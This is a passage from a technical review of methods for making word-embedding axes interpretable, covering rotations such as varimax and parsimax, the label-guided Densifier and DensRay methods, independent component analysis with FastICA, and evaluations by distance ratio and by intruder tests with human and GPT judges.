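| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.398 | 1.289 | 1.222 |
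| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.386 | 1.261 | 1.174 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.145 | 1.102 | 1.081 |

Orthogonal parsimax scored highest on skip-gram, and orthogonal varimax scored highest on GloVe. Every orthogonal version scored higher than its oblique counterpart, and the best oblique score for skip-gram was 1.398. Rotation also raised the scores of skip-gram vectors with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions.

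Quartimax did about as well as varimax, even though it tends to produce one dominant axis. The shared direction of the cone is an obvious candidate for such an axis in SGNS vectors, and Park and colleagues don't mention removing it by subtracting the mean. But one unreadable axis out of 300 would hardly change the overall score.

The orthogonal version of factor parsimony barely improved on the original vectors, and the oblique version did worse than them. Because there are so many words, the method's column term mostly forces the axes to have equal sums of squares, which does little to make their coordinates sparse.

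The word lists show the difference more directly. Park and colleagues picked five axes at random from each version:

| Original skip-gram | After orthogonal parsimax |
|---|---|
| householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic | twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet |
| score, two, best, three, four | receptors, receptor, neurons, apoptosis, neuronal |
| mining, footballer, population, laps, settled | pennsylvania, ohio, maryland, philadelphia, illinois |
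| density, census, fourier, editor, photos | paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter |
| money, toured, season, announced, banned | that, which, when, where, but |

All five rotated axes have a recognisable theme, and the last axis's theme is grammatical. Of the five original axes, only the second comes close to having a theme, since its list includes numbers. Park and colleagues didn't select these axes for their clarity, so the lists are better evidence than hand-picked examples would be, though five axes out of 300 is a small sample.

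### What happens to accuracy

Orthogonal rotation preserves all cosines, so the correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 stayed at 0.374. Analogy scores also stayed the same, at 66.8 percent for questions about meaning and 65.2 percent for questions about grammar.

In four tests that used the coordinates as input to a classifier, the results changed only slightly. For instance, accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones rose from 74.1 to 74.4 percent. The results can change because one of the classifiers, a random forest, splits the data on single coordinates, so its results depend on the choice of axes.

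Oblique varimax raised the SimLex correlation to 0.422. It also raised accuracy slightly on analogies of meaning, to 67.3 percent, but lowered it on analogies of grammar, to 62.4 percent. The higher SimLex score doesn't show that readable axes contain more information about meaning, because an oblique rotation can be undone to recover the original vectors. Carrington and colleagues had obtained a larger gain on SimLex just by stretching the axes, although they chose the stretch using SimLex's own ratings.

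### The two ends of an axis

The lists above show only the words with the highest coordinates, but the words with the most negative coordinates can also share a theme. With orthogonal parsimax, the positive ends scored 1.596 and the negative ends 1.499. Park and colleagues found that the two ends of an axis are seldom both coherent. The scores of the two ends had a rank correlation of −0.73 across the axes.

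The size of the coordinates indicates which end of each axis is easier to read. Park and colleagues compared the five highest and five lowest words on each axis and kept the end with the larger mean absolute value. This raised the distance ratio to 2.442 for orthogonal parsimax and 2.004 for orthogonal varimax. They don't report how the same choice affects the original vectors, so it isn't clear how much of the increase depends on rotation.

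On some axes, words at one end often occur next to words at the other. One axis has "depends", "rely" and "focused" at the positive end and "on", "upon" and "onto" at the negative end. Another has "years", "weeks" and "decades" opposite "many", "several" and "ago". This fits Assylbekov and Takhanov's idea that a context vector is the word vector with the signs of about half its coordinates reversed. Training gives a word's vector a high inner product with the context vectors of its neighbours. On a reversed axis, "rely" and the context vector of "on" increase that product only if the two word vectors are at opposite ends.

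### What the distance ratio measures

*Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2016) introduced the distance ratio to avoid the cost and subjectivity of human judges. But the ratio uses distances between word vectors to evaluate the axes of those same vectors. If training has placed unrelated words close together, the ratio counts them as a coherent group, even though a person would see no theme.

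The distance ratio also rises almost automatically when a rotation produces large coordinates, which varimax and related methods are designed to do. Suppose five vectors of length 1 each have a coordinate of 0.7 on an axis. That axis alone adds 0.49 to the cosine of every pair, which makes the five words look alike whether or not they share a meaning. For orthogonal parsimax, Park and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.845 between the size of the top coordinates and the distance ratio. They conclude that larger coordinates mean greater interpretability, but some of this correlation follows from how cosines work.

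Even vectors without any themes would score above 1. In a perfectly round cloud of 306,491 vectors in 300 dimensions, the top five words on any axis would have an average cosine of about 0.06 with one another, because they all lie far out in the same direction. The ratio would be about 1.08. The original skip-gram vectors score higher, probably because real words form clusters. Rotating the vectors at random would show what score to expect from arbitrary axes, but Park and colleagues don't report this control.

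Still, comparing the original vectors with orthogonally rotated ones is fair, because the rotation preserves all distances and changes only the lists of top words. The rise from 1.258 to 1.596 means that parsimax picks groups of words whose SGNS vectors are more similar. The word lists are better evidence of whether a person would also find these groups coherent.

Comparisons with oblique or sparse vectors are less reliable, because these methods change the distances between words as well as the axes. In a sparse space with 3,000 dimensions, many pairs of words share few nonzero coordinates, so their cosines are close to zero. This pushes the ratio towards 1 even if the top words belong together. A fairer test would use each method's axes to pick the words but measure all distances in the original space.

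The results of Sun and colleagues are a reason for caution here. They measured straight-line distances between vectors instead of cosine distances, and found that sparse vectors did better than dense ones:

| Vectors (300 dimensions) | Distance ratio |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.07 |
| CBOW | 1.09 |
| Skip-gram | 1.12 |
| Sparse code computed from CBOW vectors | 1.24 |
| CBOW trained to be sparse | 1.39 |
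| Sparse, non-negative fit to a PMI table | 1.55 |

Park and colleagues found the opposite order for sparse and dense vectors. The two experiments differ in the text, the type of vectors, the number of sparse dimensions and the distance, so we can't tell from them which of these caused the opposite order.

The choice of distance affects the size of the scores. For vectors of length 1, the straight-line distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance, so a ratio of 1.258 in cosine distance corresponds to roughly 1.12 in straight-line distance, which happens to match the skip-gram score in the table. Parsimax's 1.596 would become about 1.26. Scores from papers that use different distances therefore can't be compared directly.

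*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) compares the words at either end of an axis with human-made categories and gives the axis the score of its best-matching category. This score doesn't depend on distances between vectors. It relies on human judgement but doesn't require new judges for every experiment. However, an axis can only score well if its theme is among the categories.

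### Rotation guided by labelled words

The methods so far do not target a particular concept. If a researcher has one in mind, a list of labelled words can guide the rotation. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) introduces a method of this kind called Densifier. To find an axis for sentiment, for example, Densifier uses words labelled positive or negative and optimizes an orthogonal rotation to place words with the same label close together and words with different labels far apart along one axis.

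Densifier improves the rotation in small steps. Each step leaves the matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so the program replaces it with the nearest orthogonal one. The whole process takes less than five minutes, but the result is sensitive to the step size.

Rothe and colleagues used published vectors for English (Google's news vectors) and French. They trained their own vectors on English Twitter posts and on Czech, German and Spanish web pages. They don't say which word2vec model they used, so some or all of these vectors may come from CBOW instead of skip-gram.

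They tested the new axis by ranking words that weren't in the training list. On a public test of sentiment in Twitter language, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.654 with human scores, so about 83 percent of word pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. The best earlier system had reached 0.626. With only 77 labelled words, Densifier reached 0.627.

These results also show how widely the original coordinates spread a single property. For the English news vectors, one Densifier axis predicted sentiment about as well as more of them did. Accuracy started to fall when Rothe and colleagues kept fewer than 200 of the original coordinates, or fewer than about 100 principal axes. But training small vectors from the start isn't a substitute for rotation, since 60-dimensional Twitter vectors scored only 0.568 and 400-dimensional ones scored 0.661 on the same test words.

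Concreteness, the contrast between words like "truck" and "legitimate", worked about as well as sentiment, with a correlation of 0.623. Word frequency reached only 0.361 in English. Rothe and colleagues suggest this is because rare words can occur in the same contexts as common ones. The test may also have been harder, because they trained the axis to separate the 2,000 most frequent words from words ranked around 21,000 but tested it on ordering words within the top 5,000.

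Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found a way to calculate such an axis directly. Their method, DensRay, squares the distances that Densifier uses. If q is the direction of the axis and v − w the difference between two word vectors, it maximises

a · Σ (q·(v − w))² over pairs with different labels − b · Σ (q·(v − w))² over pairs with the same label

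where q has length 1, and a and b are weights, for example one divided by the number of pairs of each kind. This expression equals qᵀAq, where A is a symmetric matrix calculated from the differences. The best q is therefore the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software can find without trial and error. The other eigenvectors give further perpendicular axes, in decreasing order of how well they separate the labels by this measure.

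For example, take two positive words at (1, 2) and (1, −2) and two negative words at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The labels depend only on the first coordinate, but PCA ranks the second axis first because its variance is 4 and that of the first axis is 1. Pairs with different labels have an average squared difference of 4 on the first axis and 8 on the second. For pairs with the same label, the averages are 0 and 16. Subtracting these gives A the eigenvalues 4 and −8, so DensRay selects the first axis.

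Dufter and Schütze compared the methods on eight tests of sentiment and concreteness, mostly with the same vectors Rothe and colleagues had used. Densifier's average correlation was 0.580 and DensRay's was 0.581. When they repeated the concreteness test with 40 samples of training words, DensRay was stable, but Densifier occasionally did much worse. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, did better than both, at 0.618. Its axis is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Finding a sentiment axis therefore doesn't require a method designed for word vectors.

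They also used DensRay to find a gender axis in word vectors and then removed it. Before the removal, the occupation that most favored "woman" over "man" was "actress", with a cosine of 0.46 to "woman" and 0.23 to "man", a gap of 0.23. Afterwards, the largest such gap was 0.11, for "lawyer". Among occupations closer to "man", the largest gap fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Removing one axis thus cut the largest gaps by about half, and the rest of the difference between "man" and "woman" lay in other directions.

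## Independent component analysis and the automated intruder test

Varimax and its relatives need no labelled words, but they keep the lengths and angles that training happened to produce. Independent component analysis (ICA) first discards these by whitening the vectors, which gives every direction the same variance. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible.

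### Separating mixed sources

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, start from a room in which two people speak at once and two microphones record them. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

In matrix form this is x = As, where s contains the voices and A is the mixing matrix. Anyone who knew A could recover the voices by inverting it, but ICA has to estimate both A and s from the recordings alone.

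For word vectors, each word corresponds to a moment in time, each coordinate to a microphone, and each feature, such as "has to do with sport", to a voice. If this model is right, the 17th coordinate of "coffee" is a weighted sum of the word's values on all features, which is why nobody can interpret it.

The recordings alone don't determine A, so ICA adds the assumption that the features are independent. Two features are independent if a word's value on one gives no information about its value on the other. In the earlier example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", with royalty and sex equally strong, knowing that a word is royal doesn't help predict whether it is male. Varimax selected a different pair of axes, one with "king" and "woman" at its ends and the other with "queen" and "man". Any word with a nonzero coordinate on one of those axes has a zero on the other, so the coordinates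 are dependent. Both pairs of axes are uncorrelated, which is all that PCA can test, but only royalty and sex are independent.

### Whitening

ICA subtracts the mean vector and then whitens. If the columns of E are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix D contains the variances along them, the whitened vector is

x̃ = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

This divides each principal coordinate by its standard deviation. Afterwards, every direction has variance 1 and any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.

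After whitening, only a rotation remains unknown. The scale of each feature is arbitrary, because doubling a feature and halving its weights in A gives the same data, so we can set every feature's variance to 1. The features and the whitened vectors then both have variance 1 in every direction, so only an orthogonal matrix can connect them. For 512-dimensional vectors, this reduces the number of unknowns from 262,144 to 130,816. Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem.

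Whitening also removes the distortions that the SGNS loss allows. If all word vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix and then whitened, they differ from the whitened originals only by a rotation. ICA therefore still finds the same axes, unlike PCA and varimax.

Whitening has the drawback of changing the angles between words. Suppose the standard deviations along two principal axes are 2 and 0.5, and two words have the vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Their cosine is 0.88. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. It also magnifies directions with little variance, including any that contain mostly noise. Researchers who want readable axes and unchanged similarities can rank words by the ICA coordinates and calculate cosines from the original vectors.

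### Why normally distributed features are invisible

After whitening, PCA has nothing left to work with, since all variances are equal. ICA uses the shape of the distribution along each direction instead. If two independent features are both normally distributed, even the shape is no help. Their joint density is

(1/2π) · exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of words looks the same after any rotation, and every pair of perpendicular axes is independent. A single normal feature among others causes no trouble, because the other axes leave only one direction for it. If there are several, ICA can find the subspace they occupy but not the individual axes.

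The axes of other distributions can be found from the data. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves. Values along a direction that mixes several features therefore look more normal than values along one that follows a single feature, so ICA searches for the least normal directions.

As an example, take two independent features that each apply to a fifth of the vocabulary. A word's value is 0 with probability 0.8, and √5 (about 2.24) or −√5 with probability 0.1 each. The variance is 0.2 · 5 = 1, and the average fourth power is 0.2 · 25 = 5. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution, so each feature has an excess kurtosis of 2. An axis halfway between them measures (s₁ + s₂)/√2:

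| Axis | Values and how often they occur | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along one feature | 0 (80%), ±2.24 (10% each) | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway, at 45 degrees | 0 (66%), ±1.58 (16% each), ±3.16 (1% each) | 1 | 1 |

At an angle θ from the first feature, the variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The excess kurtosis is 2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), because multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies this quantity by the constant's fourth power, and the values for independent variables add up. It is largest at 0 and 90 degrees, where the axis follows a single feature. ICA finds these two axes, but PCA cannot, because the variance is the same along every axis.

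Excess kurtosis can also be negative. A feature that divides the vocabulary evenly, such as royal or common, has an excess kurtosis of −2, and an axis halfway between royalty and sex has −1. ICA maximises the distance from zero in either direction, so it returns the royalty and sex axes. Varimax maximises kurtosis itself, so it returns the halfway axes. When all features have heavy tails, the two criteria agree on whitened vectors, because whitening makes the sum of squares on each axis the same for every rotation. Maximising the fourth powers is then the same as maximising kurtosis.

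### The FastICA iteration

Kurtosis is a fragile measure because a few extreme values can dominate it. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a single word with a coordinate of 20 adds 16 to the average fourth power, which is only 3 for a normal distribution. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend a contrast function G that grows more slowly. They measure how far an axis is from normal by

[mean of G(y) − mean of G(ν)]²

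where y is the coordinate on the axis and ν is a normal variable with the same mean and variance. A common choice is G(y) = log cosh y, which grows roughly in proportion to the size of y. The same extreme word adds only 0.002 to its average, compared with about 0.37 for a normal distribution.

The measure approximates negentropy, which is the entropy of a normal variable with the same variance as y, minus the entropy of y. A normal variable has the highest entropy of all variables with a given variance, so negentropy is zero only when y is normal. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, among sets of uncorrelated axes, the set with the highest total negentropy also has the lowest mutual information, a general measure of dependence, between its coordinates. This result justifies the search for non-normal axes more firmly than the central limit theorem, which only makes the search plausible.

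FastICA, the usual program for this search, finds one axis as follows, with g the derivative of G (for log cosh, the hyperbolic tangent) and g′ the derivative of g:

1. Choose a random direction u of length 1.
2. Replace u by the mean of g(u·x̃) x̃ over all words, minus u times the mean of g′(u·x̃).
3. Rescale u to length 1 and return to step 2, until the direction stops changing.

The iteration has no step size to choose, and with G(y) = y⁴/4 we can work through it by hand. In the example with two features, step 2 turns a direction (u₁, u₂) into (2u₁³, 2u₂³). A direction that starts 30 degrees from the first feature moves to 10.9 degrees, then to 0.4, then to 0.00002.

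To find several axes, FastICA makes the directions perpendicular to one another after every step, either one at a time or all together. Otherwise, different starting directions could end at the same axis.

### A precursor on word counts

Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010), in *WordICA*, applied ICA to language before word2vec existed, using a table of counts as input. In a small experiment, they took 100 words from the Connectionists mailing list and counted how often each of 2,000 common words came directly after each of them. They added one to every count, took logarithms, and used ICA to extract ten components.

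The top words in one component were "will", "can", "may", "should", "would" and "must", followed by "did". Singular nouns shared another component. "Science", "psychology" and "neuroscience" had that component plus a second one, while plural nouns had it plus a different second one. A word could thus have several features, which is the main difference between this result and sorting words into groups.

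In a larger experiment, Honkela and colleagues analyzed 10,000 words from Project Gutenberg books. For each pair of 58 grammatical tags, such as adjective and verb, they looked for the two features that best separated the words with one tag from those with the other. They repeated this with different numbers of features, averaging five ICA runs each time. ICA separated the tags clearly better than singular value decomposition (SVD) did.

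ICA only rotated the whitened SVD features, so both methods had the same information, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of axes. But the score also penalised words with neither tag for lying far from the origin. ICA axes leave most words near zero, so part of their advantage may come from this sparsity rather than a better match with grammar.

### Independent components of skip-gram vectors

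Musil and Mareček (2022) applied ICA to word2vec vectors in *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*. They trained 512-dimensional vectors on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which is mostly news text, and ran FastICA for 512 components, discarding no dimensions. The published version, *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2024), specifies SGNS with a window of ten. Musil and Mareček also used a 78-million-word fiction corpus.

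For the first version, they hired one person to label the components from the news text. For each end of each component, the annotator saw the 50 most extreme words and a list of the words for which that component was the largest in absolute value. The annotator found a meaning at one end of 378 components, at both ends of 15, and at neither end of 119. Of the 378, 35 concerned sports, 28 numbers, 26 countries and 13 American states.

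By this count, 77 percent of the components are readable. But the annotator had to find themes in lists, which people do too easily, and did not label the original axes or randomly rotated ones for comparison. The words themselves make a stronger case. These examples are the authors' own selection:

| Text | Theme | Some of the most extreme words |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Sounds | rumble, booming, roar, wail |
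| Fiction | Animals | cats, predators, rats, lions |
| News | Members of Congress | Reps., R-Mich, D-Mich, D-Pa |
| News | Bands | Coldplay, MGMT, Kasabian, Metallica |
| News | People called David | Copperfield, Archuleta, Beckham, Letterman |
| News | People in general | motorcyclist, cyclist, hiker, firefighter |

Some of these features are hardly basic units of meaning. The component for Davids, for example, exists because news reports often print "David" before certain surnames. But this is a real regularity of the training text, and SGNS does not distinguish it from the regularities a linguist would care about.

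Musil and Mareček also combined pairs of components by multiplying a word's coordinates on the two. The product of the sound and animal components is highest for "growl", "barking", "purr" and "growls". The product for clothing and the army gives "fatigues", "uniforms" and "regimental". These examples are also hand-picked, and a table of countries and sports in the 2022 version includes failures. France and football give "Benzema", "Abidal" and "Anelka", all French players, but China and football give "Henan", a province, and "Welbeck", an English player also listed under Brazil. A very large value on one component can produce a high product even if the other value is small.

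The table also includes a word with several meanings, "Nakajima", which appears for Japan under football, Formula 1 and basketball. Musil and Mareček identify three different people with that name. SGNS gives all three a single vector, and ICA gives that vector high coordinates for several sports.

ICA does not favour meaning over other patterns. Musil and Mareček tried it on BERT, a language model that splits rare words into pieces and computes new vectors for every sentence. They averaged these vectors to get one for each word. Most components grouped words that contained the same piece, often a short one with no meaning of its own.

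### The automated intruder test

Musil and Mareček also used the word intrusion test. They showed people the four most extreme words at one end of an axis, together with an intruder drawn from the top tenth of words at a random end of another axis. The 512 axes had two ends each, which made 1,024 questions. Someone guessing would answer a fifth of them correctly. Three people answered the questions for both the original and the ICA axes.

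To reduce the cost, Musil and Mareček gave the test to the language model GPT-3.5. They made five sets of questions, each time drawing the four words at random from the 20 most extreme ones. The model tended to pick words at certain positions in the list regardless of what they were, so they asked each question five times, once with the intruder in each position. They counted the intruder as found if at least three of the five answers were right. They also ran a smaller test with GPT-4.

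| Judge | Original axes | PCA axes | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 317 (31%) | not tested | 426 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 (average of five sets) | 292 (28%) | 274 (27%) | 467 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | not tested | 524 (51%) |

Even perfectly readable components could not score 100 percent, because most have a theme at only one end. Musil and Mareček put the maximum at around 50 percent. It is closer to 60 percent for people, who would correctly guess a fifth of the intruders at the other ends. If people always find the intruder at a readable end and guess elsewhere, their scores correspond to about 276 readable ends for ICA and 141 for the original axes. The annotator found 408 for ICA, which may be higher because fifty words can reveal a theme that four don't, or because they make it easier to imagine one.

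The three people also agreed more often about ICA axes. All three found the correct intruder in 190 cases, compared with 90 for the original axes. They agreed on the same wrong word in 82 cases for ICA and 120 for the original axes. The published table says guessing would produce 8 agreements on a wrong word, but with four wrong words to choose from, it should be about 33. Both observed counts are higher than either figure, so people often agree on which word is odd even when it is one of the axis's own top words.

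Musil and Mareček compare people and models only by their totals, which rank ICA above the original axes for every judge. They don't report whether people and models succeed on the same axes. The questions also differed, since people always saw the four most extreme words. A model may recognise some themes that people miss. Someone who doesn't know who Archuleta and Nalbandian are will not see that all four surnames belong to people named David, while a model trained on much of the internet might.

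The 20 percent baseline doesn't quite suit the model either. A model that guessed at random each time would get at least three out of five answers right only about 6 percent of the time, and one that always picked the same position would never do so. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may therefore be further above chance than they look. The mismatch affects all types of axes equally, so it does not explain ICA's lead.

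PCA did slightly worse than the original axes with GPT-3.5. The difference of 18 questions is only about one and a half times the standard deviation between question sets, so it could be chance. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA puts most of the information into the first axes and leaves noise for the rest. The total counts all 512 axes equally, so this result is compatible with Zobnin's finding that the first few are readable.

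The original axes score above chance with every judge, but PCA axes, which are a rotation of the original ones, score about the same. The result therefore doesn't show that the original coordinates are special. Unlike the distance ratio, the intruder test at least uses judges without access to the vectors.

### Signs and differences between runs

ICA cannot determine the sign of a component, since reversing the signs of both a feature and its weights in the mixing matrix leaves the data unchanged. The Davids may be at the positive end in one run and at the negative end in another. Musil and Mareček choose the sign using what they call strong words, the words whose largest coordinate in absolute value is on that component. If the strong words' mean coordinate on the component is negative, they reverse its sign.

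This works because most readable components are one-sided, meaning that nearly all words are close to zero and a small group stands out at one end. Musil and Mareček count a component as one-sided if more than 70 percent of its strong words are on the same side. They report averages over several runs of about 361 one-sided and 161 spread-out components, although these add up to ten more than the actual total of 512. The share of the vocabulary that counts as strong at one end of a component had a correlation of 0.65 with how often GPT-3.5 found the intruder at that end. This matches what Park and colleagues found for rotated axes.

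Some components are exceptions. For example, one from vectors trained on Wikipedia has "feminist", "headmistress" and "abbess" at one end and mostly men's first names at the other. The choice of sign for such a contrast is only a convention.

FastICA also starts from random directions, so two runs on the same vectors return slightly different components in a different order. To see how much this matters, Musil and Mareček correlated every component of one run with every component of another, ignoring signs. Most components correlated strongly with exactly one component of the other run. Those the annotator had labelled generally had such a match, while those without a label mostly did not.

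The theory predicts this if some dimensions contain only noise. ICA returns as many components as the user requests, whether or not that many features exist. Where the remaining distribution is close to normal, all rotations are about equally good, so the result depends on the random start. Instability can therefore help identify meaningless components. With too few words, chance irregularities can also look like features.

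Two ICA runs may agree by chance, so *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) uses Icasso, a 2004 procedure that compares many runs. Icasso repeats ICA m times on the same d-dimensional vectors, measures the similarity of every pair of components from different runs, and merges the most similar components into clusters step by step. Ten runs on 300-dimensional vectors give about four million pairs. A quality index close to 1 means that a cluster's component is highly reproducible. Researchers can also use the index to select components before looking at their words, so that they don't favour a theme.

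*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports a similar check on newer embedding models, with eight random starts. The components most relevant to its results correlated strongly across runs. All these comparisons hold the vectors fixed, so they test the stability of FastICA, not of SGNS. Retraining the vectors, or training them on another language, could still change the axes.

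A component can also reflect a real pattern and still go unlabelled. Musil and Mareček found one whose words came from a single author's blog posts, but they recognised this only after searching the corpus for the words. The annotator had no access to the training text and could not have known.

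## PCA, varimax and ICA compared on the same vectors

Park and colleagues rotated vectors trained on Wikipedia, while Musil and Mareček applied ICA to vectors trained on news and fiction. They also used different tests, so their results can't tell us which method finds more readable axes. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared PCA, varimax and ICA on a single set of SGNS vectors. (Most of their paper asks whether the same axes recur in other languages and models.)

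### Four treatments of one set of vectors

They trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8, the 17-million-word Wikipedia extract that Mimno and Thompson also used. They made 100 training passes through the text, with a window of ten and five noise words per real pair. They then dropped all words that occurred fewer than ten times, which left 47,134.

They then gave frequent words extra weight by repeating them. They drew 100,000 words at random in proportion to frequency, which produced 14,942 different words, and added the 15,058 most frequent words that the draw had missed. The resulting table has 115,058 rows for 30,000 different words, and a word that makes up 1 percent of the text fills about 1,000 rows. They chose this weighting by comparing ICA's scores on the same analogy and similarity tests they later used to compare the methods, which gives ICA a slight advantage in that comparison.

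All four treatments start by centring and whitening this table, and differ only in how they rotate the result. The simplest is ZCA, which is the whitening formula from the previous section:

x̃ = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

In ZCA whitening, Eᵀ rotates the vector to the principal axes, D^(−1/2) scales each coordinate to variance 1, and E rotates the vector back. PCA whitening leaves out the last step. For example, suppose the word vectors have a standard deviation of 2 along one diagonal of the plane and 1 along the other. The word (3, 1) has the principal coordinates (2.83, 1.41), which PCA whitening scales to (1.41, 1.41). ZCA rotates this back to (2, 0), which is closer to (3, 1) than the PCA result is. Of all ways to whiten the vectors, ZCA gives the smallest total squared distance between the whitened vectors and the originals.

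ZCA shows how readable the original axes are after whitening. If we rotate the original vectors, the ZCA vectors rotate with them, so the ZCA axes are as arbitrary as the SGNS axes. ZCA is therefore a rough substitute for the randomly rotated axes that Park and colleagues didn't test.

Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated the distance ratio for each treatment, using the top five words on each axis and averaging over ten random choices of intruders:

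| Treatment | How it chooses the axes | Distance ratio | Corresponding cosine between top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | As close as possible to the original axes | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| PCA | By variance before whitening | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| Varimax | Few large coordinates, many small ones | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| ICA | As far as possible from a normal distribution | 1.57 | 0.59 |

To make the ratios easier to picture, the last column gives the average cosine between the top words that would produce each ratio if all vectors had length 1 and the intruder were perpendicular to the top words.

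A set of 30,000 vectors spread evenly in all directions, with no themes, would score between 1.02 and 1.03, depending on whether they are first scaled to length 1. ZCA scores barely above that, as we would expect if the original axes are arbitrary. PCA scores somewhat higher, even though its lead over the original axes disappeared in Musil and Mareček's intruder test.

The rule for choosing intruders, which Park and colleagues also used, requires an intruder to rank high on another axis. This excludes almost no words, because a typical word ranks in the top tenth of about 30 of the 299 other axes. The intruders are therefore essentially random words from the lower half. This affects all four treatments alike, but it makes the test easier than the one Musil and Mareček gave to people, where the intruder came from the top of one particular axis.

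### Words as combinations of axes

The ICA axes have clear themes. One has "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" among its top words, and another has "cars", "car" and "ferrari". Yamagiwa and colleagues name each axis after its highest-ranked word, so they call these two [dishes] and [cars].

"Ferrari" also has a large coordinate on [italian], so its vector is approximately a combination of [cars] and [italian]. Similarly, "kurosawa" combines [film] and [japanese], "fellini" combines [film] and [italian], and "sushi" combines [dishes] and [japanese]. No word has large coordinates on both [dishes] and [cars].

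They picked these words because they have large values on two of the chosen axes, so the examples show that such combinations exist but not how common they are. They also plotted the whole vocabulary on pairs of axes. On ICA axes, the cloud of words has long spikes along the axes. The same cloud, seen from a different angle, looks round on most pairs of PCA axes. The leading PCA axes mainly separate frequent words from rare ones, as Mu and Viswanath had found, while the ICA axes show no strong effect of frequency.

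### Keeping only the largest components

If a few axes are enough to describe a word, its vector should still be useful after most of its coordinates are set to zero. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by keeping only the k coordinates with the largest absolute values in each vector, so different words could keep different axes.

The comparison used 14 analogy tasks, in which an answer counted as correct if it was among the ten nearest words, and six sets of human similarity ratings. With all 300 coordinates, the four treatments give identical results because rotations don't change cosines.

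| Test | Coordinates kept | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies, share correct | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| | 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Similarity, correlation with ratings | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| | 100 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
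| | 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With ten coordinates per word, ICA keeps 69 percent of the full analogy score and 80 percent of the full similarity score, while varimax keeps 33 and 60 percent. With a single coordinate per word, the cosine between two words is 1 if they share their largest axis and its sign, −1 if they share the axis but have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise. With ICA axes, these cosines still have a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings in MEN.

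The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Varimax, 10 coordinates | ICA, 10 coordinates | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Nationality adjectives | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Currencies | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Past tense | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Opposites | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
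| SimVerb-3500 (verbs only) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

ICA does best on countries and other topics that one would expect to have their own axis. Keeping only ten coordinates preserves almost nothing about opposites or the similarity of verbs, so whatever the vectors encode about these relations is spread over many axes. "Ferrari" is therefore not typical of everything SGNS learns.

### On whitened vectors, varimax maximises kurtosis

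Varimax and ICA look for similar axes, so the gap between them is surprising. On whitened vectors, varimax is actually a form of ICA.

Write yᵢⱼ for the coordinate of row i on axis j, with n rows and d axes. For orthogonal rotations, all the methods in Crawford and Ferguson's family maximise

Σ yᵢⱼ⁴ − κ · Σ Sⱼ²

where Sⱼ is the sum of squared coordinates on axis j. Whitening gives every axis a variance of 1 and a mean of 0, and a rotation can't change that. So Sⱼ = n for every axis, and the second term is κdn², whatever the rotation. Only the sum of fourth powers is left to maximise.

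With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the kurtosis of axis j is just the average fourth power, (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ⁴, and

Σ yᵢⱼ⁴ = n · (sum of the kurtosis of all axes)

Varimax therefore chooses the rotation with the highest total kurtosis.

ICA with kurtosis as its contrast can also select directions whose kurtosis is below that of a normal distribution, so varimax and ICA are only sure to agree if the features are independent and all have heavy tails. Real word vectors only roughly meet these conditions, so the two methods may give slightly different results. Rohe and Zeng add that the features must have a mean of zero, because otherwise an orthogonal rotation of the whitened vectors can't recover them. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) notes that quartimax and varimax coincide on orthonormal data, and compares its own method with versions of ICA based on kurtosis.

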